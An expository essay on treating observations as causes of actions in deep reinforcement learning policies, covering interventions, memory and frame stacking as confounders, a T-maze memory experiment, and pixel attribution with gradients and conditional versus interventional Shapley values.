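# Observations as causes of actions: the causal interpretation of deep reinforcement learning policies

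## What does it mean to call an observation the cause of an action?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions by scoring the results. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment, such as a video game, a simulated maze, or a robot's surroundings. At each time step the environment is in some state, meaning all the facts that bear on what happens next. The agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and the observation is often an image or a short stack of video frames. Because the network computes the action from the image, it is natural to call the image the cause of the action. This causal interpretation of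 the policy is correct in a definite sense, but it explains very little when the image has thousands of pixels.

The state and the observation can differ. *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), describes the two standard cases. The agent has access to the state itself in a Markov decision process, but gets only an incomplete description of it in a partially observable one, as when a video-game player has to work out an object's motion from the current screen.

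The causal interpretation concerns a policy that has finished training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that actions that lead to high reward become more likely. The weights are then frozen, and reward normally plays no part in computing the action. "It went left because going left used to bring reward" therefore explains how the weights came about, while "it went left because the coin was on the left" explains one run of the frozen policy. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, also distinguishes the question of why a system gives this output for this input from the question of why training produced this function and not another. Buijsman's example for the second question is face recognition that worked badly on darker skin because most of the training pictures showed light-skinned people. Déletang,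 Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, likewise start with trained agents and place them in test environments.

A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so one can write it as

a = π(o)

where o is the observation, a the action and π the policy. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability. Suppose that for some image the probability of "left" is 0.7. A computer carries this out by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and going left if u is below 0.7. Writing the random number (or the seed that generates it) as an input of its own gives

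a = π(o, u)

and the function is deterministic again. Déletang and colleagues rewrite both agent and environment in this form, with the seed explicit, because an experimenter can then hold the chance element fixed. The seed, like any memory the agent keeps, is a further cause of the action besides the current observation.

### A policy for four images

A very small example illustrates most of the ideas. The image is a strip of four pixels. One pixel, the coin, is bright and the other three are dark, so there are four possible images: 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. A deterministic policy goes left for 1000 and 0100, and right for 0010 and 0001.

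One could explain this policy by listing all four images with their actions, but it is shorter to say that the agent goes to the side where the coin is. Which side the coin is on has only two possible values, while the observation has four, yet it still determines the action. It is an intermediate variable, meaning a quantity with far fewer values than the observation, through which one can explain the choice of action. Going from four values to two barely shortens the explanation, but listing every value is impossible for an image of ten thousand black-or-white pixels, which has 2^10,000 of them.

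### Causes and interventions

Philosophers disagree about what causation is. Here, "cause" has its interventionist meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a rough version: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E.

The words "in the right way" are needed because a change in X can go together with a change in Y without causing it. A barometer reading goes together with storms because atmospheric pressure drives both, and pushing the needle down by hand brings no storm. If a doctor gives patients a pill with no active effect and they recover because they expect to, the doctor's act causes the recovery, but through the patients' expectations rather than the drug. Cases like these motivate four conditions on an intervention on X with respect to Y. The intervention must replace all of X's usual causes. It must affect Y only through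 X. Nothing that brings the intervention about may affect Y by another route. The other causes of Y, those off the path through X, must keep the values they had.

In the strip, if the image 0100 is replaced with 0010 and nothing else changes, the agent goes right instead of left, so the image is a cause of the action. If 0100 is replaced with 1000, however, the agent still goes left. For deterministic settings, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines a causal effect as the difference between the value of Y when X is set to x and its value when X is set to x′, in the same background circumstances. On that definition, the effect of the image 0100 depends on which image replaces it. "The observation caused the action" is therefore true but inadequate as an explanation, largely because it leaves out which changes to the observation would have mattered.

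The interventionist sense also allows absences to be causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant counts as a cause of its death because watering it would have made a difference, even though no energy passes from the gardener to the plant. Theories that require a continuous physical process from cause to effect reject this case. The interventionist sense is more useful for images, because a dark pixel can affect a policy's action as much as a bright one.

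A structural causal model makes all this exact. It consists of a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that the model explains, computing it from its direct causes. The variables it explains are endogenous; those whose values come from outside are exogenous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill:

gas level = gas connected × gas knob

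flame = gas level × igniter

meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob, flame and meat run from 0 to 3, and the switches are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with flame = 1 and leave the other equations unchanged. In practice, this might mean using kerosene and a match. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. The usual notation for this intervention, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(flame = 1).

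The notation matters because setting a variable differs from seeing its value. P(storm | barometer = low) is high, but P(storm | do(barometer = low)) is just the ordinary frequency of storms. Atmospheric pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. Agents encounter confounding too. Déletang and colleagues built a maze in which the type of floor, grass or sand, always corresponded to the side of the reward, so an agent could reach the reward every time by using the floor as a cue.

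A mediator is a variable on the path from cause to effect. In an example from Deng and colleagues, fruit protected sailors from scurvy through the vitamin C it contained, so vitamin C is the mediator. A counterfactual describes how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, the meat came out well done, but it would have been rare if the flame had been low.

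Deng and colleagues note that nobody can generally collect data on counterfactuals in the real world, since a sick sailor cannot repeat the same voyage with more fruit. Frozen policies in simulators are a large exception. Déletang and colleagues describe a simulator that can rewind a run to any time step, change the state or the seed, and continue from there. An experimenter who holds the seed fixed can therefore test what the agent would have done if the coin had been on the right. Causal language arguably suits software agents better than it suits the sailors in textbook examples.

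### From the state of the world to the action

For an agent that acts on images, the causes line up in a chain:

environment state → observation → internal activations → action

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, draw this chain for agents that play Atari games. A function F renders the game's state, which the player usually can't access directly, as pixels. The network turns the pixels into logits, one score per action, and a selection step uses the scores to pick the action. The action then changes the state for the next time step. Deng and colleagues write this loop as one structural causal model, with the state, observation, action and reward at each step as endogenous variables. They mainly study what follows from an action and treat the policy as an intervention on the environment, whereas the causal interpretation of a policy treats the action as the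 effect.

The part of the chain inside the network is a structural causal model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations (the numbers that the layers compute) and Y is the output. The input is exogenous, the other variables are endogenous, and nothing inside the network is random. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also treat language models as structural causal models, and they extend this to all deterministic feedforward networks, whose computation runs in only one direction. To intervene, one overwrites an activation and lets the computation continue from there. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues do not claim that a network forms a causal model of its training data or learns to reason causally. The causal model describes the network itself, and does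 so unusually well, because its equations come from the program and nobody has to estimate them.

Substituting each equation into the next gives Y = f₃(f₂(f₁(X))), which is a = π(o) with the intermediate activations left out. Both the short and long versions are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models points out that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. The observation is therefore a direct cause of the action in the short version and an indirect cause in the long version. However, the short version can't be used to predict the effects of intervening on the activations.

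The strip needs only a few more symbols to have the full chain. Let c be the position of the coin, from 1 to 4, and let the environment light up pixel c. Call the pixels x₁ to x₄. One network that computes the policy, among many that would, has a single activation

h = (x₃ + x₄) − (x₁ + x₂)

and goes left if h is negative and right if h is positive. With the coin at position 2, the image is 0100, h is −1, and the agent goes left.

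An intermediate variable can lie at any of three places along the chain.

| Kind of variable | In the strip | How to set it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variable | The side on which the coin lies | Move the coin and let the environment draw the image |
| Image feature | Whether the bright pixel is in the left or the right half | Swap the image for one with the bright pixel in the other half |
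| Internal variable | The sign of h | Overwrite h partway through the computation |

Without intervention, the coin's position, the image and h always agree, so watching the agent can't show which of them an explanation should mention. Interventions can distinguish them. If we leave the coin at position 2 and set h to +1, the image is still 0100, but the agent goes right. If we instead leave the coin at position 2 and feed in the image 0010, h becomes +1 and the agent again goes right, although the coin is still on the left.

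Only the internal variable is strictly a mediator between observation and action. The environment variable is a cause of the observation. The image feature is a function of the pixels, and the program need not compute it. Setting it to "right" requires choosing a particular image, and either 0010 or 0001 would work.

### Does a function cause anything?

One objection to this is that π is a mathematical function. That π(0100) equals "left" is the same kind of fact as 2 + 2 = 4, and nothing makes 2 + 2 equal 4 at a particular moment. Buijsman argues along these lines that, strictly speaking, one cannot talk of causes in a machine learning system, for two reasons. First, such systems approximate mathematical functions, and people who ask for an explanation want to understand the function. Second, such systems are software, which several philosophers class as an abstract artifact, meaning a specification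 that a machine can execute. The specification is distinct from any machine that executes it, because a computer can malfunction while the specification has no fault.

Buijsman concedes that causal processes take place on the chip when the program runs, and that seems to be enough here. The event to be explained is that an agent went left at a certain moment. A physical machine produced that event from a pattern of charges in its memory, and an experimenter can put a different pattern there. The running program also has a direction that the mathematical function lacks. With the function alone, we can ask which images go with "left" just as well as which action goes with 0100. In the machine, overwriting the image changes the action, but forcing the action to "right" does not change the image in memory. Buijsman also attributes the one-way character of these explanations to their link with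 concrete implementations.

The dispute makes little difference to experiments. Buijsman keeps the notion of an intervention, but interprets it in terms of how the output would differ if the input did. A change of input can satisfy the four conditions once Buijsman has removed the word "cause" from them. Buijsman also accepts that the running program and the abstract function give the same answers, barring bugs and hardware faults. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the other side and include causal-mechanistic explanation in their definition of the study of networks' inner workings. A reader who prefers Buijsman's view can replace "causes" with "is what the output depends on" without changing the result of any experiment.

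### The input and what it depicts

If the reply to the objection is that an experimenter can set the input, it matters exactly what is being set. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output. They admit that this looks trivial, but they make the point because it is easily confused with a claim about the world outside the computer. To keep the two apart, they use one set of variables for an object's true features and another for the values entered into the program. The two are ordinarily equal, but an intervention sets the program's input independently of the true features. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) makes a similar distinction. It addresses the causal influence of an input on a learned function's output, and leaves the discovery of causal structure in the data to a different field.

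The causal direction in a program can even be the reverse of the direction in the world. Suppose a program predicts influenza from a patient's temperature. Influenza causes the fever, but the temperature reading causes the program to predict influenza. Entering 39 degrees changes the prediction without making the patient ill.

In the strip example, feeding the agent the image 0010 while the coin is at position 2 sends it away from the coin. So "it went left because the image was 0100" and "it went left because the coin was on the left" are separate claims, and the second holds only because the coin's position determines the image. If the environment started lighting up the wrong pixel, only the claim about the image would still be true.

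The advantage of changing the input directly, as Janzing and colleagues argue in a dispute about Shapley values (a way of dividing an output among the inputs), is that the experimenter need not know how the features affect one another in the world. It is enough that the inputs cause the output. The drawback is that the experimenter can feed in inputs that the world never produces. Atrey and colleagues object to edits to single pixels in Atari frames because the edited image does not fit the process F by which the game draws its screen, and the network's function may not be well-defined for it. They change the game state instead and let the game draw the new image. In the strip, moving the coin can produce only four images. Writing values straight into the pixels can produce sixteen, twelve of which, including 1010 and 0000, correspond to no position of the coin.

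## Is the current observation the whole cause of the action?

One can find out how a policy responds to an image by waiting until the image comes up in play, or by feeding it in directly. Watching and intervening can give different answers, as with the barometer and the storm. For a memoryless policy, whose action depends on the current observation only, they agree:

P(a | o) = P(a | do(o))

The left side is the probability of action a when the observation o occurs without intervention, and the right side is the probability of a when an experimenter supplies o.

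To see why they are equal, write the policy as a = π(o, u), where u is a random number that the computer draws afresh at each step. Then

P(a | o) = P(π(o, u) = a | o) = P(π(o, u) = a) = P(a | do(o))

The second equality holds because u is independent of the observation. The third holds because replacing the observation does not change u. A confounder would have to affect the action other than through the observation, and the only other input is u.

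The assumption that u is independent of the observation can fail. In the equations of Déletang and colleagues, a single seed feeds both the agent and the environment. This is harmless if the seed generates a long series of numbers and the two programs use different ones. If they used the same number, it would be a confounder. Suppose the environment puts the coin on the left when u is below 0.5, while the policy ignores the image and goes left when u is below 0.7. The agent then goes left every time the coin is on the left, but only 40% of the time when it is on the right. Someone who only watched the agent would think the image mattered, but feeding in images would show that it doesn't, because the agent goes left 70% of the time whatever the image.

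The observation must also include everything the policy receives. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) studies the effects of actions rather than their causes, but the same problem arises there. In its sports example, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the player is healthy and the goalie is not. The player and the goalie are each healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who can't see the player's health finds that half of the shots from close range go in. Only a quarter would go in if the coach made the player shoot from there regardless of health, because the player's health affects both the decision to shoot and the result. The paper also describes a driver who brakes on seeing the tail light of the car in front, and a drone that records the positions of the cars but not their lights. An analyst who mistook the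 drone's record for the driver's observation might conclude that the driver was reacting to the distance between the cars.

Even when both conditions hold, watching the agent shows how it acts only on observations that occur. The image 0111 never occurs in the strip because there is only one coin, so P(a | 0111) is undefined. An experimenter can still feed this image to the small network from the strip example, which computes h = 2 − 1 = 1 and goes right.

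### Memory, stacked frames and sampled actions

Many policies are recurrent, which means that the network passes some of its activations to the next time step. The action is then a = π(o, m), where o is the current observation and m is the memory, meaning the activations passed on from the previous step. If the policy samples its actions, the random number is a further input. The memory is a second cause of the action, and it can also make the current observation look more important than it is.

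Suppose an agent plays the strip game for two steps and the coin stays where it is. The agent stores the coin's side at the first step, and at the second step goes to that side whatever the second image shows. The second image now predicts the action perfectly, yet swapping it has no effect. If the coin is equally often on each side, the probability of going left is 1 when the second image happens to show the coin on the left, but 1/2 when an experimenter supplies such an image. The coin's position is a confounder, since it produced the second image and also, through the first image, the memory. If we hold the memory fixed, the equality returns:

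P(a | o, m) = P(a | do(o), m)

Here m is the memory carried over from the previous step, which a change to the current observation can't affect.

Agents need memory because one observation rarely reveals the entire state of the environment. An ideal agent would keep a belief state, a probability distribution over whatever it can't observe. Schulte and Poupart compare this to the activations a recurrent network carries forward, since both summarise the history of observations and actions. They call a policy executable if, given that history, its action is independent of the hidden part of the state. So even for an agent with memory, a hidden fact can influence the action only through something the agent has observed.

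Stacking frames is a simpler solution. A single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so programmers often give the policy the last few frames together. Whether the current observation is then the whole cause of the action depends on what counts as the observation. If it is only the newest frame, the older frames are also causes of the action, and they can confound the relationship between the newest frame and the action, just as memory can. If it is the whole stack, the policy is memoryless and P(a | o) = P(a | do(o)) holds. A stack is a memory whose contents the programmer chose in advance, so with a stack of four, something that happened ten frames ago can affect the action only if it left a trace in the last four frames.

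When the policy samples its actions, the equality still holds, but the observation determines only the probability of each action. These probabilities don't settle counterfactuals, such as how often swapping one image for another would change the action. Suppose the policy goes left with probability 0.7 on image A and 0.2 on image B, using a random number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One program might go left on A when u is below 0.7 and on B when u is below 0.2. Swapping A for B would then change the action in half of all runs, those with u between 0.2 and 0.7. Another program might go left on A when u is below 0.7 but on B when u is at least 0.8. Its probabilities are the same, but the swap changes the action in 90% of runs. Experiments that draw new random numbers for each run can't distinguish the two programs. To do that, one has to swap the image and rerun the same step with the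 same seed.

### The floor-memory experiment

It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent has any memory. Déletang and colleagues demonstrated this with a T-shaped maze. A tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates where the reward is. Grass means the left end of the crossbar and sand means the right end, and each occurs half the time. The agent's view extends only one tile around it, so the cue is out of sight when it has to turn.

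The researchers compared two trained agents, one with a layer of LSTM cells, a standard kind of recurrent memory, and one with a convolutional network, a type common in image processing, and no memory layer. Both nearly always reached the reward. An agent can do this without remembering the cue if it walks along the left wall after grass and the right wall after sand, then turns towards whichever side it is on, because its position depends on which cue it saw.

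The researchers tested for this by letting each agent see the cue and walk most of the way up the corridor, then pushing it to the opposite wall. An agent that relied on its position should continue to the wrong end, while one that relied on internal memory should come back. They ran 1,000 simulations with the push and 1,000 without.

| Probability of | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
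| Walking on the left, after grass | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Walking on the right, after sand | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Ending on the left, after grass | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Ending on the right, after sand | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Ending on the left, after grass and a push to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Ending on the right, after sand and a push to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agents barely differ in the first four rows, and only the push separates them. Both walk on the side where the reward is, so keeping to one wall isn't evidence that an agent needs the wall. After the push, the memoryless agent scored 0.107 and 0.004, far below the 0.5 that random turning would give, because it went fairly reliably to the end that matched its new position.

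The exact figures matter less than the pattern. Déletang and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a method that never returns exactly 0 or 1. For example, 250 successes in 250 runs would give 251/252, or 0.996, so the reported 0.996 may well mean that every run succeeded. They gave no confidence intervals, and they tested only one agent of each kind in one small maze. They also knew beforehand which agent had a memory layer, so the result is best read as a check that the method works. The method would detect external memory in an unknown agent only if it was of the kind that the analyst had thought to disturb.

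At every step, the memoryless agent's action depended only on its current observation and the random draw. The cue still had a large effect on where the agent ended up. Changing it from sand to grass raised the probability of ending on the left from 0.023 to 0.990, and we can read this effect directly from the table because the cue was random. But the past could affect the agent only through its position, so once the push had changed that position, the network had no stored information it could use to correct it.

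The agent with memory shows the opposite. In ordinary runs, being near the right wall correlated with ending on the right. But when a push moved the agent near the right wall after it had seen grass, it ended on the left. Its observation near the wall therefore predicted its choice well in ordinary runs but poorly under intervention.

Déletang and colleagues warn that storing information in the environment can make an agent fragile. Later work suggests that agents can also easily do this by accident. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how an environment can serve as memory and reports evidence of this in five settings. The agents did not have to be designed to use the environment this way, since leaving a path behind them was enough. The paper treats this more as an opportunity than a danger, because such traces might replace some of an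 agent's internal memory.

### Actions also cause observations

If the observation causes the action, and the action (by moving the agent) causes the observation, the explanation may seem circular. The circle disappears once each variable has a time attached. Leaving out the random numbers and writing w for the state of the world, the equations for a memoryless agent are

w₂ = W(w₁, a₁)

o₂ = O(w₂)

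a₂ = π(o₂)

and likewise for every later step. Unrolled in time, the loop becomes a chain:

w₁ → o₁ → a₁ → w₂ → o₂ → a₂ → w₃ → …

The world's state also affects its next state directly, so there are arrows from w₁ to w₂, from w₂ to w₃, and so on. Every arrow points forwards in time or from one stage to the next within a step, so no path returns to its starting point. The first action is one cause of the second observation, which is a cause of the second action. Replacing o₂ can change a₂ and everything after it, but not o₁ or a₁.

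The chain also shows how confounding can arise. In a memoryless agent, earlier events can affect a₂ only through o₂. If the agent has memory, o₁ can affect a₂ through what the network stored as well as through a₁, w₂ and o₂. This makes o₁ a common cause of o₂ and a₂.

### Why the policy responds as it does

The weights are missing from these equations because they are constant while a frozen policy runs. They are still causes, since different weights could have produced a different action from the same image. The observation (with the random number, if there is one) can be the whole cause only relative to a fixed policy. When researchers pool recordings from several stages of training, the weights vary, and they influence both the current action and, through earlier actions, the current observation. The weights are then a confounder, even though the policy is memoryless at every stage.

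*Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause is an event that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is what makes the triggering cause produce that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. Similarly, an observation triggers an action, and training is the structuring cause that explains why this observation leads to this action.

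Dretske modelled his theory on animal learning, which brings it close to reinforcement learning. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe his example of a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. From the start, some state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on, but it doesn't affect whether the rat presses the lever. After enough rewards, that state causes the rat to press. The triggering explanation is that the light affects the eye, then the brain, then the paw. The structuring explanation is that pressing brought food when the light was on. For the strip, the image 0100 triggers the move left, and the structuring explanation would be that going left brought reward when the coin was on that side.

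Dretske goes further and argues that people's beliefs explain their behaviour as structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that when we ask why someone did something, we aren't asking about their learning history. We could explain the actions of a person who had existed for only five minutes by citing their reasons. The same belief can also lead to very different behaviour depending on what else the person believes and wants, so the history of how it came to cause one movement won't explain another.

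These objections seem right about ordinary explanations of action, but they don't undermine the distinction itself. Suppose someone set a network's weights at random and happened to match those of a trained policy exactly. Both networks would respond identically to every image and every intervention, so the explanation of why either one went left at a given moment would be the same. Only the explanation of how it came to respond that way would differ. The training history can therefore suggest what a policy responds to, but it can't replace experiments on the policy itself.

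### A complete cause can be a poor explanation

For a deterministic, memoryless policy with fixed weights, the observation fully determines the action. In principle, one could write the policy as a table with an entry for every possible image, and sixteen entries would be enough for the strip.

A common input for agents that play Atari games is a stack of four grey frames, each 84 pixels high and 84 wide. Each pixel takes one of 256 values. The number of pixels is 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224, so the number of possible inputs is

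256^28,224 = 2^225,792 ≈ 10^67,970

By comparison, an agent that received sixty new inputs a second would receive fewer than 2 × 10^18 in a billion years. Almost all of the table's entries are for visual noise that would not appear in any game. An agent with memory would need an even larger table, with an entry for every possible history of inputs.

The network describes the same function much more briefly, because a few million weights can determine every entry in the table. But a person reading the weights still wouldn't learn why the agent went left.

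Another problem with the table, besides its size, is that nothing in one entry connects it to the others. Suppose we ask why an agent moved its paddle down in Pong, and someone looks up the current input and finds "down" beside it. This answer is true and, for this policy, leaves out no cause that varied. But we can't learn from it whether the agent would still have moved the paddle down if the ball had been higher, the opponent's paddle had been elsewhere or the score on the screen had been different. Each of those changes produces a different input, which has its own entry.

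## Can an action be attributed to individual pixels?

A table with one entry for every image explains little, so a natural next step is to ask which pixels in a single image made the agent act as it did. Attribution means dividing responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. If a few dozen pixels were almost entirely responsible for an action, they would explain it much better than the whole observation would.

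The effect of an image depends on which image replaces it, and Janzing and colleagues note that an attribution also needs an alternative input for comparison. Suppose the agent in the strip sees 0010 and goes right. This image differs from the alternative 1000 in pixels 1 and 3, but from the alternative 0100 in pixels 2 and 3.

### Gradients and perturbations

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. It is quick to compute for all pixels at once, but it is no use when the output is the chosen action. A policy that takes the highest-scoring action keeps taking it until another action scores higher, so the chosen action is piecewise constant in the pixels. Its gradient is zero within each region where the action stays the same and undefined at the boundaries where it changes.

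Gradient methods therefore explain the action scores, not the action itself. In the strip network, h = (x₃ + x₄) − (x₁ + x₂), so the gradient of h is −1 for pixels 1 and 2 and +1 for pixels 3 and 4 in every image. These signs correctly show whether increasing a pixel's value raises or lowers h, but whether that would change the action depends on how far h is from zero.

A gradient also covers only very small changes. Integrated gradients, a method that Janzing and colleagues review, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x:

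attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then sum to f(x) − f(x′). h rises from −1 at 1000 to 1 at 0010, and pixels 1 and 3 each get 1, half of the increase. Halfway along the path, both pixels are half bright. If applied to the action itself, the method would give every pixel zero even though the action changes, because the integral leaves out the jump.

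Perturbation methods change part of the image and run the policy again. They need no gradients, so they work on the action directly. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of a binary feature as the difference between the predicted probabilities when the feature is 1 and when it is 0, with all other features held constant. The paper notes that methods for images do the same by setting part of the picture to a baseline value. Repeating this across the image and plotting the results gives one kind of saliency map. Whether such maps are reliable has to be tested in separate experiments.

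Changing one part at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the coin is two pixels wide and covers pixels 3 and 4, and the policy goes right if either is bright. Darkening only one of them doesn't change the action, so neither seems to matter, but darkening both does change it.

### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination of parts. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. Let N be a set of n players and v(C) the value that a coalition C achieves together. The Shapley value of player i is

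φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions C that leave out i. If the players join one by one in a random order, φᵢ is the average amount by which the value rises when i joins.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a motion needs a majority of the 100 votes. Any two parties can pass the motion, so it succeeds when the second party joins. Each party joins second in a third of the possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though one has only 2 seats.

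Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to v(N) − v(∅). Players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares, and a player who never contributes gets nothing. If a game's values are a weighted sum of two other games' values, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

For a policy, the players are the pixels and v(C) is the output when only the pixels in C are known. The network still requires a value for every pixel, so the analyst has to choose values for the missing ones. Most disputes about Shapley values concern this choice.

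### Two policies that agree on every real image

The simplest choice is to take the missing pixels from a comparison image. Consider two policies for the strip:

- Policy F goes right if x₃ + x₄ exceeds x₁ + x₂, and otherwise left. This is the strip network, with ties going left.
- Policy G goes right if x₁ + x₂ = 0, and otherwise left.

Both go left for 1000 and 0100 and right for 0010 and 0001. To explain why the agent went right on 0010 and would have gone left on 1000, let v be 1 for right and 0 for left. Pixels 2 and 4 are the same in both images, so they get zero attribution, which leaves four combinations of pixels 1 and 3.

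| Pixels taken from 0010 | Image | F | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1000 | left | left |
| Pixel 1 | 0000 | left | right |
| Pixel 3 | 1010 | left | left |
| Pixels 1 and 3 | 0010 | right | right |

Under F, each pixel adds nothing if it joins first and 1 if it joins second:

φ₁ = φ₃ = ½ [(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = ½

Under G, pixel 1 adds 1 in either order and pixel 3 adds nothing:

φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1, φ₃ = ½ [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

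These values reflect a real difference between the policies, since G never reads pixel 3. But the difference comes entirely from the images 0000 (no coin) and 1010 (two coins), which never occur in the game. Both policies earn the same reward in training, so training could produce either. The attribution therefore depends on how the policy responds to off-distribution inputs, the kind that training never included. This is useful to know if the game might change, but it less clearly belongs in an explanation of why the agent went right in the game as it is.

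Shapley values can also be the same for policies that respond differently to pixel changes. Suppose F went right in a tie. It would still agree with the other policies on every real image, but would go right on both 0000 and 1010. Pixels 1 and 3 would again get ½ each, even though changing either one would be enough to make the agent go right, whereas the original F requires both changes.

### Conditioning on pixels or setting them

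Instead of choosing one comparison image, one can average over many. This is the approach of SHAP, a popular software package. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its use on agents, the model is the policy, the input is a state and the output is an action. There are two ways to take the average:

- conditional: v(C) = E[f(X) | X_C = x_C]
- interventional, also called marginal: v(C) = E[f(x_C, X_rest)]

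The conditional average uses only observations in which the known pixels have the given values. The interventional average sets the known pixels to those values and draws the rest from their usual joint distribution, whether or not they fit the known ones.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional average with a very simple function, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs are 0 or 1, each half the time, and they are always equal. The function doesn't use x₂, so x₂ should get no credit. With conditioning, however, knowing x₂ reveals x₁:

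v(∅) = 1/2, v({1}) = x₁, v({2}) = x₂ = x₁, v({1, 2}) = x₁

φ₂ = ½ [(x₁ − 1/2) + (x₁ − x₁)] = x₁/2 − 1/4

This is 1/4 when x₁ is 1 and −1/4 when x₁ is 0. With intervention, setting x₂ gives no information about x₁, so v({2}) stays at 1/2 and φ₂ = 0.

As with the barometer, seeing a value differs from setting it. If the aim is to learn how the inputs affect the output, the average should be taken under the intervention do(X_C = x_C), and Janzing and colleagues show that this gives the interventional formula. SHAP's original theory used conditional averages, with interventional ones as an easier approximation. They conclude that the approximation is correct and that attempts to "improve" it are a mistake.

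The strip shows why the method of averaging over missing pixels matters for a policy. Suppose the four real images are equally likely and we attribute the choice of "right" on 0010 to individual pixels, using each method in turn.

| Average and policy | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional, F or G | 1/8 | 1/8 | 23/72 | −5/72 |
| Interventional, F | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
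| Interventional, G | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1/2, the difference between the agent's probability of going right on 0010, which is 1, and its average probability of going right, which is 1/2. The conditional values are the same for F and G because they depend only on real images. Under G, pixel 3 even gets the largest conditional value, although G doesn't depend on that pixel. The interventional values differ between the two policies, but again only because they use images with no coin or more than one.

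In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) shows that when two features are correlated, their conditional Shapley values are the average of the values they would have if the first caused the second and if the second caused the first. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. This applies to the pixels of the strip, which are correlated even though none of them affects another.

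### The case for respecting dependence

The main objection to the interventional average is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. In Rozenfeld's own example, a model's features are a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, and mixing values from different people produces licence holders who are too young to drive. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averages in their 2025 framework partly for this reason, arguing that nobody can interpret a policy's response to a state that doesn't exist. They also think the interventional average's advantage of giving unused features zero credit matters little in practice, because learned networks tend to use every feature to some degree.

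Rozenfeld replies that impossible inputs are a practical problem that one can often reduce, while the flaw in conditioning is fundamental. The practical problem is severe for images, because the game never produces most possible images. But the interventional average still measures what the policy does with its inputs, whereas the conditional average measures how much a pixel helps predict the action. That can be useful to know, but it doesn't show that the pixel caused the action.

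Another objection is that attribution should use interventions on the world instead of on the program's inputs. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) consider a model that receives the season and the temperature but predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Interventional Shapley values give the season nothing. But the season affects the temperature, and 13 degrees is warm for winter but cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues therefore let an intervention on one feature change the features it causes. If the model is f = βx₂ and the expected temperature x₂ given the season x₁ is αx₁, the season gets ½αβx₁ for its indirect effect. It gets the full αβx₁ if the average includes only orders in which causes come before their effects.

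Causal Shapley values for the pixels of a single frame are the same as the interventional ones. The state of the game determines all of these pixels, and changing one doesn't change the others. Heskes and colleagues treat features that only share a common cause the same way. The two kinds of values can differ for a stack of frames, where an older frame may affect a newer one through the agent's action, and for environment variables such as a ball's speed and position.

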